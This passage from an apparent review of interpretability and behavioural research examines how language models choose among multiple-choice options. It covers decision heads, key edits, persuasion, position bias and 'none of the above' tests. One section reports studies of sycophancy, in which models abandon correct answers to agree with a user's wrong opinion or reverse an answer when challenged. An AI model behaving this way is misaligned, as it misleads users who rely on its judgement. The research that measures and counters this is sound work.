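The approximation works well for finding a token that gets about as much attention as the true favourite, but less well for the tokens just behind it. Since those tokens may include the runner-up option, the fit doesn't show that one number correctly ranks the losing options. The factor $\alpha$ was positive on every test prompt, as the argument requires, though the fitting procedure had forced it to be positive on the training prompts.

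The equation above also leaves out the rotary position encoding, which makes $\gamma$ depend somewhat on a token's distance from the end of the prompt, but the fitted version includes it. Removing the encoding from the heads' full attention scores left the option with the most attention unchanged in 94–100% of prompts, so an option's distance from the end has little influence on the choice.

### Moving the high number to another option

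A direction that predicts attention may not control the answer, so Sun and colleagues tested this by editing the keys. They removed the component along the routing direction from every key that the decision head could read, which erased the differences in $\beta$ between the options. They then added a component of eight standard deviations along that direction to the key at the newline after one option. They did this for each of the four options, so if the edit had no effect, the model would choose the edited option 25% of the time.

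| Model | Edit along the routing direction | Random direction | Values edited, attention unchanged | Gain in the chosen label's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 55.7% | 24.9% | 25.0% | 29.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 75.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 87.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 51.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, both heads | 89.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 63.8 |

The first three columns of figures show how often the model picked the option the researchers had chosen. The last column refers to the edit along the routing direction. The two controls did nothing, so the effect depends on this particular direction and on where the head attends. Llama still picked a different option in more than four cases out of ten, probably because other heads still supported its original answer.

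The query-key scores left open whether the head's query matches one particular answer, such as Magellan, or a general mark that earlier layers can put on any option. This result suggests a general mark, because a single direction fitted across many questions works on different questions. If the query matched one particular answer, that direction would do little to make another option match it. Kamath and colleagues' example from Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggests a general mark.

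The edit is a weaker test of whether the losing options matter, because it erased their numbers before raising the chosen one. An earlier version of the paper came closer to testing this by adding the routing direction to one option's tokens in Llama and leaving the other options alone. As the edit grew, the model picked that option on a steadily larger share of prompts, until the effect levelled off. But that share would rise smoothly even if the answer to each question switched suddenly, as long as different questions switched at different edit strengths. To tell whether each answer changes gradually or suddenly, researchers would have to track the winning label's lead on individual prompts before the switch.

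The researchers also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys to protect the models from persuasion. Accuracy on test questions with appeals rose from 53.7% to 75.1% in Llama and from 48.8% to 90.1% in OLMo, and about 95% of the answers to prompts without appeals stayed the same. When they left one of the three kinds of appeal out of training, accuracy on that kind still rose by 8.5–45.2 points. They trained the correction to favor correct answers, so it may use more than the original routing feature. But a change to the keys can only affect where the heads attend, so the correction's success is further evidence that appeals change the answer by redirecting attention.

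### Comparison with the heads in Chinchilla

An appendix to the paper compares decision heads with the two main kinds of head in the Chinchilla study.

| | Correct letter head | Content gatherer head | Decision head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends from the final position to | The correct option's label | The end of the correct option's text | The end of the selected option's text |
| What determines where it attends | The query, which specifies a label | Not established | Mainly one number in each option's vectors |
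| What it passes on | The letter | Information that correct letter heads use in their queries | The option's identity |

Sun and colleagues regard content gatherers as more similar to decision heads, and decision heads may be the same kind of head studied in more detail. In the rank-one form of a decision head, the options' own vectors determine the order of preference, and the query sets only its strength. This differs from Lieberum and colleagues' guess that a content gatherer matches a compressed version of the question against the options.

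In this respect, decision heads are the reverse of correct letter heads, whose queries specify which label to read. Both kinds of head involve a tetrahedron. In correct letter heads, it describes the keys that the query has to match, while in decision heads it describes the information that the head copies after selecting an option. A model could use both in sequence, with a decision head selecting the option and later heads finding its label. This is an inference, because Sun and colleagues traced the circuit back from the decision heads but not forward to the label.

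### How an appeal changes the number

An appeal doesn't change the decision heads' weights, so it must change the vectors that these heads read. To find out how, the researchers wrote control versions of the appeals that replaced the target's name with a phrase such as "a person". They kept the versions that left the model's answer correct. Then they copied the outputs of earlier attention layers, only at the option tokens, between runs with the original appeals and runs with the control versions.

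These swaps changed the answer, and much of the effect passed through the decision heads. Holding the decision heads' attention patterns fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and transferring only the changed attention patterns restored a substantial part of it. The most influential layers were generally several layers before the decision heads. An earlier version of the paper placed these influential layers at 8 to 12 in Llama.

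The researchers then looked for individual attention heads in these earlier layers that read the appeal from the option tokens and affected the answer. Copying the outputs of eight selected heads from the run with the original appeal into the run with the anonymous one closed 72% of the gap in the correct option's probability in Llama, but only 12% in Gemma. Copying in the opposite direction closed 46% of the gap in Llama and 63% in Gemma. These heads are clearly an important route by which the appeal affects the answer, but not always the only one.

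Sun and colleagues describe the earlier heads as reading persuasive keywords. The heads do favour the target's name. When they attended from the target option's text to the passage, each token of the name received about six times its proportional share of the attention. But names received only 29% of that attention in total, and ordinary words received 53%.

Appeals can produce wrong answers even without naming the option. Replacing names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, reduced the share of appeals that produced a wrong answer from 46.7% to 33.6% in Llama and from 53.9% to 26.7% in Qwen. The same decision heads still had the largest effects. An option's score can therefore rise because the passage describes the option, not only because it repeats the option's words.

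### Opinions that reach the final position first

Other work suggests that persuasion can also act on the query. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and two other models on science questions from MMLU. In the prompts, the user names a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". The study used only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and wrongly with it.

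They patched the final position, one layer at a time, in two kinds of prompt. One kind gave the correct option a different label and included no opinion, and the other included an opinion. In Llama, patching the relabelled prompts had almost no effect before layer 17, the layer that contains the decision head in Sun and colleagues' Llama model, but patching the opinion prompts had an effect from about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

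In Llama, a small set of early heads carries the opinion. Removing their outputs eliminated most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions and barely reduced its accuracy on the plain questions. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten strongest early heads were also among the ten strongest on open-ended trivia questions, which have no letters to copy. The later heads that retrieve the answer worked in both kinds of prompt, but the opinion redirected them to the wrong option.

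This is hard to reconcile with the rank-one form if the opinion redirects those heads through their queries. In that form, a change in the query can make the head's preference stronger or weaker but can't switch it to another option. The two studies may have found different ways to redirect attention. A long appeal before the list can change the options' vectors as the model processes them, whereas a statement that names "(B)" can leave a reference to B at the final position. An opinion stated after the list could not change the options' vectors. Directions in the query that the rank-one form omits could then matter more than they did in Sun and colleagues' prompts.

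*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations where the user disputes the model's first answer. As Gemma-3 produced its second answer, the heads from which a probe could best detect sycophancy attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, including the user's disagreement. Steering these heads made the model reverse fewer answers. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppresses the original answer and promotes another when the user only asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting an alternative.

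### Answers that change for good reasons

Persuasion is an unusual reason for changing an answer, so Sun and colleagues also tested the decision heads on BBQ, the set of questions about social bias. Each question has three options and two versions of its context. The shorter version doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the right option is that it can't be determined. The longer version adds evidence for one of the other two options. The researchers copied each head's output from the longer version into the shorter one, using 500 pairs per model.

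L17H24 in Llama and L29H11 in Gemma had the strongest effects of all the heads in their models. Copying L17H24 alone changed the answer to the one the evidence supports in 44.6% of cases, and copying L29H11 alone did so in 47.4%. OLMo's decision head ranked second in its model, at 40.4%. Qwen's two heads ranked first and third but seldom changed the answer. The stronger one reduced the lead of "can't be determined" over the supported option from 22.8 logits to 11.5, which is still a large lead.

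The decision heads therefore respond to legitimate evidence as well as to persuasion. But this test mostly copied whole outputs, so it can't show whether one number per option also determines the choice on these questions. The longer contexts changed which answer was correct, and the appeals changed which answer the model gave. Neither test shows what sets the number for "white" when the model reads an ordinary question with no added passage.

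### A graded score or a yes-or-no verdict

A softmax over one number per option is almost exactly the score-and-softmax algorithm, and moving the high number to another option often changes the answer. This is the most direct evidence so far that the model compares the options when it selects one. How much this matters for the whole process depends on what the number measures.

The number could be a graded estimate of how well the option fits the question. It could also be binary, high for an option the model has accepted and low for the rest. The softmax would then only pick out the accepted option, and the differences among the rejected ones would be too small to matter.

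The model reaches such a verdict on option A before reading the other options, so it can't have compared A with all of them. It may have judged A acceptable on its own merits, or it may have matched A to an answer it already had, which would be retrieval. In these prompts the question comes well before the list, so the model could recall "Magellan" early and mark that option as soon as it appears.

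The study's findings about appeals look partly like this kind of match. The target option's tokens attend to the passage, disproportionately to the target's name, and receive a higher score. If the model can recall "Magellan" from the question, the tokens of the "Magellan" option might attend to the recalled answer in the same way. The decision head would then compare four scores, each measuring how well an option matches something the model retrieved earlier.

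A simple check would be to compare the numbers on the wrong options in the control prompts, where no appeal has raised one of them. If the number is graded, it should be higher on a plausible wrong option than on an absurd one, and the wrong option with the highest number should usually be the model's second choice. If it is a verdict, all three wrong options should have about the same low number. The near-ties that the researchers removed before patching would be especially useful, because the two leading options should have similar numbers if the number is graded.

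## What behaviour shows when questions and options are changed

Researchers can also change a prompt and record only the answer. This works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect, so it covers many more models than the circuit studies do. If a model's answers differ from those a proposed algorithm would give, that algorithm can't be the whole explanation. Matching answers are much weaker evidence, because several algorithms would often give the same answer.

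### Moving the correct option

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave the correct option the same label in every question. LLaMA 30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when the correct option was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 scored highest with C (74.2%) and lowest with D (60.9%). The 20 models in the study favoured different letters, even within a family trained on the same data, so the training data alone can't explain the preference.

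A model that favours A might favour the letter or the first position in the list. To separate the two, the researchers tested the model with shuffled labels, so that the first option might be B or D, and with no labels, so that the model had to write out its chosen option. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the four labels. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the ordinary format, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 without labels. They concluded that the bias comes mostly from a preference for certain letters. But removing the labels also removes the need for label binding, and with it any errors in looking up the label. Some models, including LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B, remained clearly biased without labels, so position must matter too.

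PriDe, the correction that brought Llama 3.1 8B's answers on HellaSwag close to the accuracy of its best attention head, comes from this study. It assumes that a label's probability is the product of a fixed preference for the label and the model's belief in the option text beside it:

$$P(\text{label } i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(i)\; P(\text{option text at } i).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a constant for each label and a signal from the options, which combines a fixed-label preference with one of the other algorithms. Suppose the signal is 2.0 for white and 1.7 for grey, and the model adds 0.5 to whichever option is A. It chooses white when white is A (2.5 to 1.7) and grey when grey is A (2.2 to 2.0). If grey's signal were only 1.0, the model would choose white in either order. Grey's signal could be its own score or its resemblance to a recalled answer, so the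 change of answer doesn't show which of the two the model uses.

### How often answers change, and toward which letters

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked 41 models with public weights each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once under every label. If the model keeps choosing the same option text, its answers to that question are spread evenly over the labels. Only questions on which the model changes its mind can make one letter more common than another. If $F$ is the share of such questions, $g_i$ the share of their answers that fall on label $i$, and $K$ the number of options, label $i$ receives a total share $f_i$, where

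$$f_i - \tfrac{1}{K} = F\,\big(g_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\big).$$

Suppose a model changes its answer on 20% of questions and picks A in 40% of those answers. If its other answers are spread evenly over four options, it picks A 28% of the time overall. A model that changes its answer on 60% of questions and picks A in 30% of those answers reaches the same total. The same overall share can therefore come from a strong preference for A that affects few questions, or from a weaker preference in a model that is uncertain about most of the test.

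The unstable questions were mainly those on which the model gave its top two options similar probabilities in the original order. The gap between these probabilities distinguished unstable from stable questions with a median AUC of 0.85. The white and grey example follows the same pattern, and on such questions the output evidently reflects how strongly the model favoured the losing option. However, the gap would also be small if the model recalled an answer that resembled two options about equally. Ok and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

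Ok and colleagues' results are evidence against a simple constant preference for each label. Dividing out the average preference with PriDe made the unstable answers less concentrated on the favoured letters, but left the share of unstable questions almost unchanged. If the preference were constant, removing it should have made the answers agree across option orders. Ok and colleagues suggest that the estimate may be inaccurate or that the preference may vary from question to question, but they don't separate these explanations. The order may also change the options' own scores, since the tokens of each option can attend to earlier options but not later ones.

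Combining the model's probabilities from one option order and its reverse was more effective, and reduced the number of unstable questions by about a third. However, accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, so a stable answer does not show that the model answered correctly.

Li and Gao traced GPT-2's preference for "A" to particular components and reduced it by editing a vector in the model's MLPs. GPT-2 is an extreme case, because its choices hardly followed the option texts when Robinson and colleagues reordered them, so the texts did little to offset the preference. Ok and colleagues mention later methods that prune biased nodes or alter attention heads and MLP vectors. Chinchilla's single letter heads would be natural targets for such edits. But a successful edit would only locate the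 constant letter preference, and wouldn't show how the model produces the signal it is added to.

### Hiding the options until the model has answered

Researchers can make a model follow the retrieval account explicitly. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked each model for a free answer without showing it the options, then had the same model match that answer to one of the options. They compared this two-step method with the ordinary format on 1,140 MMLU questions and the 1,172 test questions of ARC-Challenge.

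The table gives the MMLU results in percent. "Unstable" is the share of questions on which the chosen option text changed when the researchers rotated the list. The last column comes from a third format, in which the model scored each option without seeing the others.

| Model | Ordinary format, accuracy | Ordinary format, unstable | Hidden options, accuracy | Hidden options, unstable | One option at a time, accuracy |
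|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 81.6 | 12.6 | 82.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 83.1 | 16.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 68.5 | 31.8 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 49.4 | 55.9 |

On MMLU, answering first and then matching the answer to an option was about as accurate as the ordinary format for three of the four models. A model that worked this way internally could therefore do about as well as those three, so accuracy alone can't rule out retrieval. Qwen, the fourth model, lost almost six points on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, all four models lost accuracy, from 1.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini to 7.3 for Llama.

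Qwen's drop in accuracy suggests that the list of options contributes something the model can't produce alone. When Qwen wrote its first answer with the options in the prompt, and then matched that answer to an option in the same way, its accuracy on MMLU recovered to 73.3%. The list may have helped it select an answer, or may only have led it to use the wording of an option, which is easier to match.

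When the researchers rotated the options but kept the free answer fixed, Llama still chose different options on about half the questions. These changes all came from the matching step. Sensitivity to order can therefore arise after a model has given an answer, so it doesn't show that the model compares the options when it decides. Many of Llama's free answers were probably wrong and matched no option well, in which case its choice of option would have been a guess. Llama ran on two different hosting routes, so small differences between its columns mean little.

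If a model recalls an answer and then matches it to an option internally, it must also be able to recognise the same answer in quite different words. Hanna and Feng tried an automatic matcher that looked for the same wording and then for similar meaning. Its choice never changed with the order of the options, but accuracy on MMLU fell to 37–47%, and 14–20% of the questions got no usable answer. With the same matcher, GPT-4.1 mini scored 83.4% when it had seen the options first.

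### Scoring one option at a time

In the third format, each prompt contained the question and a single option, and the model rated that option from 0 to 100. The option with the highest rating was taken as the model's answer. The model never saw two options together, so its rating of one did not depend on the others. Accuracy was higher than in the ordinary format in three of the eight combinations of model and test, and lower in the other five.

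The losses seem to come from not comparing the options, but the ratings were also crude. Nearly all of Llama's and Qwen's ratings were multiples of five, and about a quarter of their MMLU questions ended in a tie for first place. Depending on how the ties were broken, Qwen's accuracy could have ranged from 59.6% to 78.3%, which includes its 74.3% in the ordinary format. Scores inside a model may be less coarse, so absolute scores could still be enough for most questions.

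Scoring each option separately isn't enough for options such as "all of the above". On the 78 MMLU questions with such an option, the models scored 45–60% when they rated options separately and 58–83% in the ordinary format. In the ordinary format, then, they must use the other options to judge at least some answers, rather than scoring every option on its text and the question alone. Models could still give ordinary options absolute scores and treat "all of the above" as a special case, choosing it when they have already accepted several others.

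### Removing the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, so the models had no question from which to recall an answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. Llama 2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag.

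Memorised test answers don't seem to explain this. The models hardly beat the baseline when they saw the question with blank options, with no options, or with the correct answer beside all four labels, even though a model that had memorised the correct letter could still have given it.

To test whether the models used relations between the options, the researchers also showed them one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted several options, its score was the average it would get by guessing among them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they judged the options as a group. But this scoring ignores how confident the model was in each option it accepted. Giving each option a graded score on its own, then applying a softmax to the scores, would keep that information and could do better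 without any relative judgement. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better with separate judgements.

Newer models can still score well above chance from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found this in all 12 models they tested, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. The models' written reasoning suggests how they do it. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because everything else belongs in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out. The bottle was in both lists, so whether the model chose it depended on the other options.

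The models often tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, a model's guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time when it answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. A model could then recall an answer to the guessed question and look for it in the list. Above-chance accuracy without the question therefore shows that the model used information from the options, but not that it chose by comparing them.

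Models that can use such clues without seeing the question may not rely on them when they can see it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions to test for this reliance and found none in 12 models. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the same distinction about newer tests such as MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions, but it may not use the same clues when it sees them.

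### Removing the correct option

If the correct option is missing, a model that always takes the highest-scoring option will pick the next best. A model that has recalled an answer could instead detect that no option matches it and choose "None of the above" if that is offered.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" on suitable MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by 30–50% for most of the 28 models, even though all of them wrote out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option instead, the results stayed close to normal. Having the phrase in the list evidently had little effect by itself, but the models often chose a wrong option when the phrase was the correct answer.

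A model that only recalled an answer and matched it to the options would do better than this if it required a close match, because the models could recall most of the answers. With a looser threshold, it could still fail by accepting the nearest option. The drop was much smaller in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that models calculate a mathematical answer first and then find that it is missing, whereas in ethics they have to evaluate each option. If so, the same model may retrieve an answer for some questions and compare the options for others. But a wrong number is also easier to reject on its own than a debatable statement, so a model that judged each option separately could show the same difference.

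Some of the failure is a learned habit. *None of the Others* (2025), which proposes a similar test, notes that such options are common in exams but usually wrong, so association alone would make a model avoid them. Tam and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they trained Llama 3 8B on suitable examples, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option. The model had become more likely to choose the phrase, even when it was wrong. The wording also mattered. Without this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.3% with "None of the above" and 13.4% with "Answer not found", although both mean that the other options are wrong.

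The plausibility of the remaining options also affects the choice. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct option from its lists and added "none of the above". When the other options were picked at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models tested chose "none of the above" in 93–100% of cases. When the lists kept their own wrong options, the models chose it in 79–88% of cases on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and in only 7–37% on a set of legal cases. Graded scores would produce this pattern if "none of the above" had a moderate score that plausible wrong options could exceed. A graded match to a recalled answer would also produce it, since plausible wrong options tend to resemble the right one.

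Moving "None of the above" to a different position is a sharper test for models that answer immediately with a letter. By the end of that option, the model can judge whether the phrase is correct if it is option D, but not if it is option A, because it hasn't read the other options yet. A model that relies on judgements stored at the end of each option should therefore do worse when the phrase comes first. Written reasoning would hide this effect, because the model can review all the options before it answers.

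### Answers after written reasoning

The circuits described in earlier sections produce a letter immediately after the prompt. Most current models can write out their reasoning first, which puts hundreds of tokens between the options and the letter. The final position can attend to all of these tokens, including any sentence that already states the model's choice. The label heads may then only need to copy a letter from that sentence.

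Reasoning changes some answers. In Hanna and Feng's tests, it raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU from 81.8% to 89.1% and Llama's from 59.1% to 65.6%. So on at least 7.3% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 6.5% for Llama, the model's immediate choice didn't determine its final answer. GPT-4.1 mini hardly improved on ARC-Challenge, where it was already right 95.8% of the time. On questions that easy, the model would usually make the same choice before reasoning as during it.

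Reasoning also tends to reduce the effect of moving the correct option. Zheng and colleagues had found that it helped little in GPT-3.5. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using newer models without their extended thinking modes. The table shows the difference in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct option.

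| Model | Immediate answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The gap shrank in six of the eight models tested, but not in DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5.2. Individual answers can remain unstable even when the gap shrinks. In Hanna and Feng's tests, reasoning reduced Llama's preference for particular letters, cutting the standard deviation of its accuracy across labels from 5.6 to 0.8 points. But its answer still changed with the order of the options on 53% of questions, compared with 55% without reasoning.

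Models also often seem to give the same answer after reasoning as they would give immediately. Balepur and colleagues gave models only the options and found that the two answers matched far more often than chance would predict. Similarly, probes by Cox and colleagues could often predict the final answer before the reasoning began. But a model that solves the same problem twice will often reach the same answer, so agreement doesn't show that the first choice caused the second. The steering experiments by Cox and colleagues don't settle this either.

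Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, asked six models to review their own answers for up to five rounds. The models seldom corrected a wrong first answer in the multiple-choice format, but made more changes, both good and bad, to free-form answers. The paper attributes the lack of correction to "logit inertia", meaning that a label's score is hard to raise if it starts low. But the earlier answers were still in the conversation, so the models might have copied their previous letter.

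To test whether the immediate-answer circuit still determines the answer, researchers would have to intervene after the reasoning, for example by redirecting a decision head such as Llama's L17H24 to another option just before the final letter. If the model had written "so the answer is B" and still answered B despite the edit, the written conclusion would have replaced selection by the head. Making the same edit before the reasoning would show whether an early preference affects what the model writes.
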